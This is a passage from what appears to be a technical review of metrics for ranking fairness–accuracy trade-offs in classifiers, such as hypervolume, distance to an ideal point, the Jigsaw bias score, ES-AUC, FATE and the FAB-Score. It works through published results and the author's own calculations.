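A front consists of the best scores, which are partly luck. Suppose a method has ten settings that all produce equally accurate models, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 0.8 points too high on average, compared with about 0.4 points for three settings (own calculation). A developer who picks the front from test results therefore overstates the method's performance, and can overstate it more by trying more settings.

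The usual safeguard is to choose the front on validation data and measure it on test data, but one model on the validation front may still dominate another on the test data. This happened with Han and colleagues' method that uses several discriminators. On the tweets, the models chosen under the 10% limit had an average test accuracy of 64.2% and a fairness score of 95.7. Those chosen under the stricter 5% limit did better on both, with 72.4% and 95.9. Accuracy under the 10% limit had a standard deviation of 9.2 points over five runs, so one or two poor runs may explain the difference.

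Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, object to removing such models from the front after testing, because a user who relied on the validation data might have chosen one of them. Removing them also rewards a method for returning as many models as possible, since only those that do best on the test data are kept. Feurer and colleagues propose keeping all the models from the validation front and drawing two fronts from their test scores, an optimistic one through the best models and a pessimistic one through the worst.

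Feurer and colleagues tried this with precision and recall on a dataset of German credit applicants, and measured each front by its hypervolume, which is larger for better fronts. When they searched 500 configurations of a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) instead of 200, the validation score rose from 0.643 to 0.656. The optimistic test score also rose, from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. More searching made the front look better but exposed an unlucky user to worse models. Feurer and colleagues call one method better only if its pessimistic score beats the other's optimistic score. By this test, the random forest beat a linear model after 200 configurations, but neither was better after 500.

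Measurement error also makes it harder to tell whether one model dominates another. If two models are equally good on two metrics and the measurement errors are independent, then half the time one will appear to dominate the other. A model that is truly better on both metrics, by one standard error of the difference on each, will appear to dominate in only about 71% of tests (own calculation). Requiring differences larger than the error bars prevents most false eliminations, but it leaves even more models on the front.

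*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) instead estimates the uncertainty in the curve itself. It trains a single model to estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness on a dataset, then adds confidence intervals that account for the limited data and the imperfect estimate. An auditor can compare a finished classifier with these intervals. If the classifier is clearly less fair than the interval at its level of accuracy, there is good evidence that a better trade-off was available. The data are not enough to establish that if the classifier falls inside the interval.

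## Turning a trade-off curve into one number

When two methods' trade-off curves cross, neither method dominates the other. Researchers can still rank them in two main ways. They can pick one model from each curve and measure its distance from an ideal point, or they can measure the area each whole curve covers.

### Distance to an ideal point

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, borrowed the first option from multi-objective optimisation and called it the distance to the optimum (DTO). If a model has performance P and fairness F, and the ideal values are P* and F*, then

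DTO = √((P* − P)² + (F* − F)²)

Fairness here is 1 minus the gap between groups, so higher is better for both metrics and a lower DTO is better.

Their ideal point combines the best accuracy and the best fairness in the comparison, even if these come from different models. They divide each metric by its best value, which puts the ideal at (1, 1). In their tests on tweets, the best accuracy was 74.9% and the best fairness was 92.9%. A model with 74.5% accuracy and 81.5% fairness scores 0.995 and 0.877 after the division, so its DTO is √(0.005² + 0.123²) = 0.123.

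A model that dominates another has a smaller DTO, provided that neither exceeds the ideal on any metric. DTO can also select compromises that a weighted sum misses. For example, model B from the section on constraint weights, with an error and a bias of 0.26 each, is 0.37 away from the point where both are zero, while A and C are each 0.41 away (own calculation).

The formula also weighs fairness against performance at a rate that varies from model to model. For small changes, one point of fairness counts as much as (F* − F) / (P* − P) points of performance. With the ideal point at (1, 1), that is 3 points of accuracy for a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness of 0.70, but only 0.9 for a model with 0.78 and 0.80. Moving the ideal point changes these rates and can reverse the ranking of the same two models (own calculation).

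| Ideal point (accuracy, fairness) | DTO of (0.90, 0.70) | DTO of (0.78, 0.80) | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), perfection | 0.316 | 0.297 | second |
| (0.90, 0.80), best observed values | 0.100 | 0.120 | first |

The first model's largest shortfall from perfection is 0.30, in fairness, and squaring gives large shortfalls extra weight. Its fairness is only 0.10 below the best observed value, a smaller shortfall than the second model's 0.12 in accuracy. In general, a metric affects the distance more when its ideal value is further away. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues prove a version of this for performance. If two models are equally far from the ideal point and the ideal performance then rises, the model with the lower performance ends up further from the ideal point.

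Adding other models to the comparison reverses the order of two real models in *Balancing out Bias*, although neither of them changes. One was trained with equal total weight for men and women, and the other with equal weight for every combination of gender and profession. In a comparison of four models that predict professions from biographies, the first had a DTO of 0.089 and the second 0.092. A larger comparison included a fairer model, which raised the best fairness from 92.6% to 94.4%. The second model's DTO there was 0.095, and the first's would have been 0.106 (own calculation).

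A fixed ideal of (1, 1) avoids this problem, but DTO can still rank a useless classifier above a useful one. In the comment example from the first section, the classifier has an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.25 between the false positive rates of the two terms, so its DTO is 0.28. A classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.80 and no gap, so its DTO is 0.20, which is better. With F1 in place of accuracy, the useful classifier has the better DTO, at 0.37 against 1.00 (own calculation).

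### Four methods and seven ways to choose a model

DTO scores a single model, so anyone comparing methods must first choose a model from each. In a 2023 experiment for *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues examined how much this choice matters. They used the biographies described earlier, with 28 professions and four groups, and compared four debiasing methods:

- INLP repeatedly removes information about a person's group from the model's representation of the text.
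- ADV is adversarial training with one discriminator.
- DADV uses several discriminators and pushes them to pick up different information.
- A-ADV also gives the discriminator the person's true profession.

They applied seven selection rules to the validation data and then measured each chosen model's DTO from (1, 1) on the test data. The table gives these distances multiplied by 100. The limits are in percentage points relative to the model without debiasing.

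| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 5 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 10 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
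| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 5 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 10 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |

Each of the four methods ranks first under at least one rule, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the rule. Earlier studies used several of these rules, which makes their results hard to compare.

INLP's win under the highest-accuracy rule is the least convincing. On the validation data, it had the worst DTO of the four under that rule, at 49.7 against 48.8 to 49.6 for the others, and it would not have won under any of the seven rules. It came first on the test data because its fairness was 8 points higher there than on the validation data, while the others gained only 4 or 5 points.

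The highest-fairness rule ignores performance, so it can select a model with poor accuracy. The INLP model it selected had a test accuracy of 29.8% and a fairness of 100%. Professors make up 29.9% of the training biographies, so this looks like a classifier that labels everyone a professor. But such a classifier should also have perfect fairness on the validation data, where the reported value is 86.6%.

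The ranking depends on the choice of ideal point too. Han and colleagues also consider 82% a sensible ideal accuracy, about what the model without debiasing achieves. With that ideal, the models in the first row would have distances of 23.8 for ADV, 24.5 for A-ADV and 24.8 for DADV, so ADV would move from third place to first (own calculation).

### The area under the curve

To avoid choosing a model at all, Han and colleagues propose the area under the performance–fairness curve, or AUC-PFC. (It has nothing to do with the AUC that measures a classifier's performance.) If P(F) is the best performance a method can reach with a fairness of at least F, then

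AUC-PFC = ∫ P(F) dF

The area under a staircase curve is a sum of rectangles, one per model. With the models ordered from least to most fair, each rectangle's height is the model's performance, and its width is the increase in fairness over the previous model, starting from zero. If method X offers three models with accuracy and fairness of (0.90, 0.60), (0.80, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.90), its area is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.76.

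Han and colleagues also describe AUC-PFC as what remains after subtracting the region between the curve and the ideal point. They give the area of that region as the integral of DTO over the angle around the ideal point, but the area is half the integral of DTO squared over that angle. For a quarter circle with a radius of 0.2, the correct formula gives 0.031 and theirs gives 0.314 (own calculation).

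On the biographies, DADV had the largest area, at 44.5 (again multiplied by 100), followed by A-ADV with 44.0, ADV with 43.6 and INLP with 39.8. INLP is clearly last, but the other three are close, and Han and colleagues don't report how much these areas vary over repeated runs. Raising accuracy by one percentage point over half the fairness range adds 0.5 to the area (own calculation), which is about the size of DADV's lead over A-ADV. Han and colleagues equate an increase of only 0.01 on this scale with a gain of one percentage point in both performance and fairness, which greatly understates how much area such a gain adds.

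The area includes every part of the curve, even where the models are useless. For example, we can compare method X with a method Y that is worse wherever accuracy is above 0.60 (own calculation).

| | Most accurate model | Middle model | Fairest model | AUC-PFC | Area above an accuracy of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.90, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.60, 0.90) | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Y | (0.88, 0.60) | (0.78, 0.80) | (0.60, 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.12 |

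Y has the larger total area because of its fairest model. If 60% of the texts are harmless, that model could be a classifier that flags nothing. Building one requires no debiasing, and adding it to X's models would raise X's area from 0.76 to 0.82.

The partial AUC-PFC addresses this by counting only the part of the area that meets a condition, such as a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or a maximum DTO. One of Han and colleagues' examples requires an accuracy above 0.49. With a minimum of 0.70, as in the last column of the table, X scores best. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but a minimum accuracy is easier to discuss with the classifier's users than the position of an ideal point.

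### Hypervolume

Most recent studies use hypervolume instead. It starts from a reference point that is worse than the models on every metric and draws a rectangle from that point to each model. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once:

HV = area of the union of the rectangles from r to qᵢ

r is the reference point and qᵢ is the position of model i. With three metrics, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume, hence the name hypervolume. For two metrics, hypervolume is closely related to AUC-PFC. It equals the staircase area when the reference is at (0, 0), and the partial area in the table above when the reference is moved to an accuracy of 0.70.

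For a single model, the hypervolume is the product of its distances from the reference point along the two axes, so moving that point can reverse the ranking of two models (own calculation).

| Reference point (accuracy, fairness) | Hypervolume of (0.9, 0.5) | Hypervolume of (0.7, 0.8) | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | second |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | first |

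With the first reference point, a point of fairness near the first model is worth 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 points of accuracy. With the second, it is worth 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. When an accuracy of 0.6 counts as worthless, an accuracy of 0.7 is barely acceptable, and the 0.1 above that level becomes very valuable.

### How recent studies choose the reference point

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) use the worst possible values, a performance of 0 and a bias of 1, as the reference point. They compared three ways of weighting training examples on 11 datasets: equal weights, weights calculated from the data, and weights found by an evolutionary search. Each method got 1,000 model evaluations per run. The equal budget matters because adding a model can never reduce the hypervolume, so a method that tries more models has an advantage.

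The evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on ten datasets when the metrics were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the bias metric was based on false negative rates. Part of this difference may come from scale, because the second metric multiplies each group's gap by a probability, which makes its values smaller. If a bias metric never exceeds 0.05, removing all the bias can raise the hypervolume by only about 5%, and small differences in accuracy can hide the improvement (own calculation). Saini and colleagues offer another explanation, that demographic parity can improve when a model treats every group worse.

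Researchers can also choose a reference point that favours one metric. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, set theirs at (2, 1) to favour fairness, because they found the fairness loss harder to reduce than the classification loss. Their plots show classification first, so the 2 presumably belongs to classification. If so, the point favours fairness even though it is further away on the classification axis. For a model with a classification loss of 0.3 and a bias of 0.1, a given reduction in bias counts (2 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1) = 1.9 times as much as the same reduction in classification loss. With a reference point of (1, 1), it would count only 0.8 times as much (own calculation).

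Their reason is questionable, though, because how much performance to give up for less bias depends on the people the classifier affects, not on how hard bias is to reduce in training. The top two methods also scored nearly the same. On toxic comments, their method had a hypervolume of 0.73 and EPO, an earlier method, had 0.72, with no spread reported for the four runs. An ordinary weighted sum had 0.53. Its most fairness-oriented model had an accuracy of about 51%, which Du and colleagues compare to a random model, but such models still add to a front's area.

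*FairRF* describes a reference point that depends on the results: the worst value of each metric on any front, plus 0.5. This margin can determine which method wins. Suppose method M produces one model that beats the worst observed values by 0.08 on both metrics. Method N produces two models, each of which beats the worst value by 0.10 on a different metric and equals it on the other. Most users would probably prefer M's compromise. If the reference point is the worst observed values themselves, M has a hypervolume of 0.0064 and N has zero. If the reference point is 0.5 further away on both metrics, N wins with 0.350 to M's 0.336 (own calculation).

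The general formula explains why. If H is the hypervolume measured from the worst observed values, A and B are the largest improvements on the two metrics, and D is the extra margin, then

HV = D² + D × (A + B) + H

The first term is the same for every method. As D grows, the second term outweighs the third, so the ranking depends increasingly on the two ends of the front. One end is the most accurate model, which often has little debiasing, and the other is the fairest model, which may give nearly every input the same prediction.

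However, the hypervolumes reported in *FairRF* don't match this description. With a margin of 0.5 on both metrics, every front would have a hypervolume of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but 38 of the 40 reported averages are lower, and the lowest is 0.036 (own calculation). The study may have rescaled the metrics or used a different reference point. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell what exchange rate between the two metrics underlies its finding that random forests had the highest hypervolume in five of eight scenarios.

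### Standard and inverted hypervolume

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the most careful account of their reference point. They rescale each metric so that the best and worst values in the comparison become 1 and 0, then place the reference slightly beyond the worst corner. The margin shrinks as the fronts contain more models, and with ten settings per method it is at least a ninth of the range. In the example of M and N, the range is 0.10 on each metric, and N overtakes M only when the margin exceeds 1.6 times the range. The 0.5 in that example is five times the range (own calculation). A drawback of rescaling is that a single very bad model can stretch the range for every method.

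They also report an inverted hypervolume, which uses a reference point near the best corner, so smaller values are better. It measures how bad a method's worst settings are. With the reference at (1, 1), method X from above has an inverted hypervolume of 0.08. If X had a fourth setting whose model scored 0.60 on both accuracy and fairness, the inverted value would double to 0.16, while the standard hypervolume would stay the same because other models dominate the new one (own calculation).

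Sakata and Fukuchi compared their own method, GFB, with four others on two sets of photographs and two sets of personal records. GFB lets the user change the trade-off after training. FairBiNN, one of the other four, needs a separately trained model for each setting.

| Data | Hypervolume: FairBiNN / GFB | Inverted hypervolume: FairBiNN / GFB |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.23 |
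| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.25 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.14 |

On UTKFace and COMPAS, the standard and inverted hypervolumes give conflicting results. FairBiNN reached some better trade-offs, but some of its settings produced poor models. The standard hypervolume is the relevant measure for someone who can test all ten models and discard the bad ones, while someone who must choose a setting in advance has reason to care about the inverted one. But the inverted hypervolume can penalise a method for offering more choice, because adding a model never improves the score, even if no other model dominates the new one.

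The comparison may also favour GFB because Sakata and Fukuchi selected its model by hypervolume on validation data, and hypervolume is also the measure used to compare the methods. They selected the models of two competitors, EPO and YOTO, by their loss.

To test how much the reference point mattered, they varied the margin from half of the range down to an eightieth. The hypervolume rankings stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed little on UTKFace and COMPAS, and the inverted rankings were also largely stable. This is reassuring for reference points of this kind, but the test always moved the reference by the same fraction of the range on both metrics. It didn't cover moves along one axis, like the one from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0) above, or margins several times the range. The fronts themselves may also partly explain the stability, since a method that is better nearly everywhere will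 rank first with almost any reference point.

### Does respecting dominance justify the number?

Defenders of these measures point out that they respect dominance. Saini and colleagues cite as one advantage of hypervolume that a front has a larger hypervolume than any front it dominates. They add that a larger hypervolume often indicates a front that is closer to the best possible one and offers a wider range of trade-offs.

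Any joint metric needs the first property, but it guarantees the right answer only when one curve dominates the other, which a reader can already see on the plot. Researchers want a single number for curves that cross. Neither curve dominates in that case, so the ranking depends on the exchange rate between performance and debiasing that the geometry implies. A larger hypervolume is also not evidence of dominance, since Y had a larger area than X without dominating it.

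A better defence, at least for areas, is that the number has a clear meaning. The area under a staircase curve is the average performance a method can deliver if the required fairness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with performance counted as zero where the method cannot meet the requirement. For method X, this average is 0.76. But it is strange to assume that all requirements are equally likely. Requirements below 0.60 make up 60% of the range, and X's most accurate model meets all of them, so that model alone accounts for 0.54 of the 0.76, or 71% of the area (own calculation).

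The assumption becomes more reasonable if the reference point is set at the lowest performance and fairness a user would accept. Models outside those limits add nothing to the area, and the area averages over requirements that someone might actually have. The limits will differ between users, as they did in the study of stakeholders' thresholds, so one reference point won't suit every user.

A study can report the reference point at which its ranking changes. For models with (accuracy, fairness) scores of (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.8), and a reference fairness of 0, the two hypervolumes are equal when the reference accuracy is 0.37 (own calculation). The first model therefore ranks higher for a website operator who would never accept an accuracy below 0.5. A reader who disagrees with that limit can see that it would have to fall below 0.37 to change the ranking.

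## Scores that combine performance and bias for a single model

A website choosing between two finished classifiers has only a few numbers for each, not trade-off curves. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers in comment moderation and medicine proposed four formulas that combine such numbers into a single score.

### The Jigsaw competition score

In 2019, Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, to detect toxic comments with less bias towards identity groups. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to slides that Jigsaw presented at Data Council.

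The contest score builds on three AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had defined for each identity:

- Subgroup AUC uses only the comments that mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't. It is low if the classifier gives harmless mentions high toxicity scores.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the identity with harmless comments that don't. It is low if the classifier gives toxic comments about the group low scores.

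Jigsaw's earlier score, pinned AUC, used a single number for each group. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC could hide some kinds of bias when the share of toxic comments differed between groups.

The contest covered nine identities. For each kind of AUC, the score takes the generalised mean over the identities with an exponent of −5. *MAFIA* (2024), a study of debiasing for language models, gives the full formula with its default weights:

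score = 0.25 × AUC + 0.25 × M₋₅(subgroup AUCs) + 0.25 × M₋₅(BPSN AUCs) + 0.25 × M₋₅(BNSP AUCs)

The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) gives the same weights and recommends the score as an easy way to compare debiasing settings.

The exponent gives the identity with the lowest AUC a large influence on the score. Suppose the BPSN AUC is 0.43 for one identity, as it was for "homosexual" in the early version of Perspective, and 0.95 for the other eight. The ordinary mean is 0.89, but the generalised mean is 0.65. A small improvement for the lowest identity raises the score 116 times as much as an equal improvement for one of the others (own calculation).

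We can also compute the score for the comment example from the first section. That example has labels but no toxicity scores, so we use the AUC of the labels, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (own calculation).

| | "gay" | "Christian" | Generalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

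The overall AUC is 0.85, so the score is 0.82. A constant classifier has an AUC of 0.5 on every set of comments, so its score is also 0.5.

Computing the metric from labels instead of scores can change the result a lot. The grading code in mlebench, OpenAI's benchmark of AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the same exponent, weights and nine identities, but it rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the AUCs. A classifier that ranks all comments perfectly but gives each one a toxicity score below 0.5 would get 1.0 under the formula and 0.5 from this code (own calculation).

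The score's main weakness as a measure of debiasing is that its bias terms also measure performance. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several ways of training a toxicity classifier. Fine-tuned models had the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs, but not the best results on a metric that only compares the scores given to harmless comments from different groups. The study suggests that their advantage may have come from a higher overall AUC rather than less bias.

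The score can also miss bias entirely. Suppose harmless comments score up to 0.45 if they mention a certain identity and up to 0.30 otherwise, while every toxic comment scores above 0.50. All the AUCs are perfect, so the Jigsaw score is 1. But if a website flags everything above 0.40, the only harmless comments it flags will be ones that mention the identity (own calculation). Borkan and colleagues simulated this kind of shift, and only their two average equality gap metrics, which the contest left out, detected it.

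Some later studies report the generalised means separately instead of adding them up. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate speech benchmark, does this for all three means, with the same exponent. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) computes one value for each kind of AUC in tests of language models compressed to use less memory. Separate values show whether a model tends towards wrongful flags or missed abuse, but they do not always determine which of two models is better.

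### Equity-scaled AUC

Researchers in medical imaging often divide AUC by a penalty for differences between groups. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FairMedFM*, a benchmark of medical imaging models, take this score from Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, and write it as

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the standard deviation of the groups' AUCs. Elsewhere, Jin and colleagues use the same symbol for the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC. The choice can determine which model ranks higher.

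Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.95 for one group and 0.85 for another, and a second model has 0.83 for both. The second model is worse for both groups. We take each model's overall AUC to be the average of its two group AUCs, although a real overall AUC also depends on comparisons between groups (own calculation).

| Definition of Δ | Δ of first model | ES-AUC of (0.95, 0.85) | ES-AUC of (0.83, 0.83) | Higher |
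|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, dividing by the number of groups | 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.830 | first |
| Standard deviation, dividing by one less | 0.07 | 0.841 | 0.830 | first |
| Highest AUC minus lowest | 0.10 | 0.818 | 0.830 | second |

The groups' distances from the overall AUC also add up to 0.10, so the second model would rank higher with a summed penalty too. If the penalty is the average of those distances, 0.05, the first model ranks higher.

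The problem with the larger penalty is general. If the better-served group has an AUC of a and the other has b, the last version of the score is

ES-AUC = ((a + b) / 2) / (1 + a − b)

Its slope with respect to a has the same sign as 1 − 2b, so it is negative whenever b is above 0.5, meaning the model does better than chance for the worse-served group. Improving the model for the better-served group then lowers the score, and levelling down raises it. With the first version in the table, the slope has the same sign as 1 − b, so an improvement for either group raises the score.

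That protection does not hold for three groups. The first version gives an ES-AUC of 0.844 for a model with AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85, but 0.850 for a model with 0.85 for all three (own calculation). Jin and colleagues avoid this case in classification by splitting every attribute into two groups, such as white and non-white patients, but this can hide differences within the larger categories.

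The score also depends on units. If a developer writes the AUCs as percentages, the standard deviation in the two-group example is 5 instead of 0.05. The first model then scores 90 / 6 = 15, and the second scores 83 (own calculation).

A higher ES-AUC, like a higher Jigsaw score, may have little to do with bias. *Equitable artificial intelligence for glaucoma screening with fair identity normalization* tested a method that makes a model give features similar importance across racial groups. Overall AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and ES-AUC from 0.77 to 0.81. If Δ had not changed, the higher AUC would still have raised ES-AUC to about 0.80 (own calculation).

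*FairEnc* (2026), a study of glaucoma detection, reports ES-AUC along with the AUC of each group and of the worst-served group, so readers can check whether a model with a better ES-AUC has a lower AUC for any group.

### FATE and its baseline

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, proposed a score called Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency, or FATE. It compares a debiased model with a baseline model:

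FATE = (P − P_b) / P_b − λ × (B − B_b) / B_b

P and B are the debiased model's performance and bias, P_b and B_b are the baseline's, and λ is the weight on bias. Xu and colleagues use accuracy for P and set λ to 1. If debiasing lowers accuracy by 3% and bias by 50%, both relative to the baseline, FATE is −0.03 + 0.50 = +0.47.

Because both changes are relative, dividing FPED by the number of terms does not affect FATE. But the baseline determines how much a given amount of bias is worth. FATE ranks models in the same order as

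P − λ × (P_b / B_b) × B

so the less biased the baseline, the more performance FATE will give up for each point of bias. In tests on Fitzpatrick-17k, a set of skin disease images, the baseline had an accuracy of 87.5%. The gap between light and dark skin was about 1.0 percentage point in true negative rate and 10.4 points in true positive rate. With λ at 1 in both cases, reducing the gap by one point was worth 88 points of accuracy for the first metric and 8 points for the second (own calculation).

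Xu and colleagues' method had the highest FATE of the six debiasing methods on that dataset for all three of their bias metrics. It also had the lowest accuracy, at 84.7%, and its F1 was 5 points below the baseline's. For the true negative rate, it cut the gap from 1.0 percentage point to 0.48, which gave a FATE of +0.49. When Xu and colleagues doubled the weight on the bias penalty in training, the gap was 1.10 and FATE was −0.13. The second gap had a standard deviation of 0.60 over three runs, so random variation could explain much of the difference.

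*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Kong, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) uses FATE with F1 in place of accuracy. On the same images, the baseline had a gap of only 0.0013 on one of the bias metrics. An existing method, FairPrune, reduced the gap to 0.0008 but lowered F1 from 0.510 to 0.483, for a FATE of +0.33. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 0.0012 and raised F1 to 0.520, but its FATE was only +0.10. Few clinics would prefer FairPrune's result, since its gap is only 0.0004 smaller and its F1 is 0.037 lower.

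A mistake in the baseline can change the sign of the score. On a second dataset, Kong and colleagues list a baseline with an F1 of 0.735 and a gap of 0.006. The HSIC method was worse on both, with 0.700 and 0.008, so its FATE should be −0.38, but they report +0.82. Their FATE values for that metric are consistent with a baseline gap of 0.06, so either the printed gap or the calculation has a misplaced decimal point (own calculation).

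We can apply FATE to Yi and Zubiaga's Instagram-to-Vine results, with F1 as the performance measure, the sum of FPED and FNED as the bias measure, and λ set to 1 (own calculation).

| Model | F1 | FPED + FNED | FATE against BERT | FATE against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 22.0 | 0 | +0.41 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 60.2 | −1.44 | 0 |
| De-BERT | 0.64 | 44.0 | −0.81 | +0.18 |
| De-RoBERTa | 0.62 | 59.0 | −1.53 | −0.09 |
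| FC-BERT | 0.41 | 3.0 | +0.62 | +0.54 |
| FC-RoBERTa | 0.57 | 18.1 | +0.23 | +0.51 |
| ID-XCB (BERT) | 0.73 | 54.0 | −1.10 | +0.15 |
| ID-XCB (RoBERTa) | 0.76 | 37.7 | −0.31 | +0.46 |

FC-BERT, which seems to have labelled nearly every session "not bullying", ranks first with either baseline. ID-XCB with BERT has a much higher F1 but a FATE of −1.10 with plain BERT as the baseline. The order of the other models depends on the baseline. Plain BERT ranks above ID-XCB with RoBERTa when BERT is the baseline, but below it when RoBERTa is.

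FC-BERT's win follows from the formula. With λ at 1, any classifier with zero measured bias has a FATE of P / P_b, which cannot be negative. A constant classifier with FC-BERT's F1 would get 0.41 / 0.54 = +0.76. A smaller λ would help, since ID-XCB with RoBERTa overtakes FC-BERT when λ is below 0.41 (own calculation), but a developer would have to justify that weight by something other than the ranking it produces.

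Xu and colleagues advise using FATE only alongside separate performance and fairness metrics. In this table, FC-BERT's F1 of 0.41 alone shows that something is wrong.

### The FAB-Score and the choice of mean

In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) wanted a score that would detect medical language models that are fair only because they always give the same cautious answer. They tested four models on two yes-or-no questions based on hospital records, which asked whether a patient needs immediate emergency care and whether a patient should get opioid painkillers. Each case had 12 versions that differed only in the patient's stated race and gender, plus one that left both out.

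Their fairness score, mFARM, combines five measures of how the model's predicted probabilities differ between these versions. The Fairness-Accuracy Balance score, or FAB-Score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy A and this fairness score F:

FAB = 2 × A × F / (A + F)

The kind of mean determines how far a good result on one metric can compensate for a poor result on another. In an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.10 in fairness offsets a loss of 0.10 in accuracy, however low accuracy already is. In a geometric mean, equal relative changes cancel out, so doubling one value offsets halving the other. A harmonic mean gives the lower value still more influence. For small changes in a harmonic mean of accuracy (A) and fairness (F), one point of accuracy offsets (F / A)² points of fairness.

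Adappanavar and colleagues combine the five fairness measures with a geometric mean because they think success on one kind of fairness should not make up for failure on another. On the emergency question, the BioMistral model scored 0.27, 0.18, 0.82, 1.00 and 0.79 on the five measures. The arithmetic mean of these values is 0.61, the geometric mean is 0.50 and the harmonic mean is 0.39 (own calculation). The reported mFARM score is 0.47, slightly lower than the geometric mean of the published values. If any measure is zero, the geometric mean is zero too. When the models were given only a patient's age and main complaint, Qwen had an mFARM score of 0 on the emergency question, so its FAB-Score was also 0 regardless of its accuracy.

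The harmonic mean makes it harder for a useless classifier to outscore a useful one. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the emergency cases, so a classifier that gave every patient the same answer would have an accuracy of 0.50. If its fairness score were 1, it would compare with a useful model as follows (own calculation).

| Accuracy, fairness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
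|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone (0.50, 1.00) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Useful model (0.70, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

But 0.67 is still higher than the FAB-Scores of all four original models on the emergency question, which ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Mistral had an accuracy of 0.51, about the same as guessing, and a fairness score of 0.92. Its FAB-Score of 0.66 was nearly the same as that of Qwen, which had an accuracy of 0.63. Fine-tuning on the task raised the accuracy of all four models to between 0.73 and 0.74, and their FAB-Scores to between 0.68 and 0.80.

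A simple improvement would be to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect classification as 1. The FAB-Score would then be 0 for the program that gives everyone the same answer, 0.05 for Mistral and 0.38 for Qwen (own calculation).

For the same arithmetic mean, a harmonic mean is also higher when the two values are closer together, which makes sense only if equal values mean equally good results. Fine-tuning BioMistral on the painkiller question raised its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.87 and lowered its mFARM fairness score from 0.80 to 0.67. The arithmetic mean hardly changed, but the FAB-Score fell from 0.77 to 0.76 because the two values had moved apart. However, an accuracy of 0.80 is not comparable to an mFARM score of 0.80, because accuracy is the share of correct answers and mFARM is calculated from the sizes of statistically significant differences.

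Significance tests also make measured fairness depend on the size of the test set. Each of the five measures leaves out differences that are not statistically significant, and fewer differences reach significance in a small test set. A model could therefore look fairer on the 273 painkiller cases than on the 1,020 emergency cases, even if the underlying differences were the same.

### Rescaling an unbounded bias sum

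To use a harmonic mean with FPED and FNED, we first have to turn their sum into a fairness score between 0 and 1. Subtracting the sum from 1 doesn't work, because the result can be negative. For ID-XCB with BERT, it is 1 − 54 = −53, and the harmonic mean of −53 and 0.73 is 1.48, above the supposed maximum of 1.

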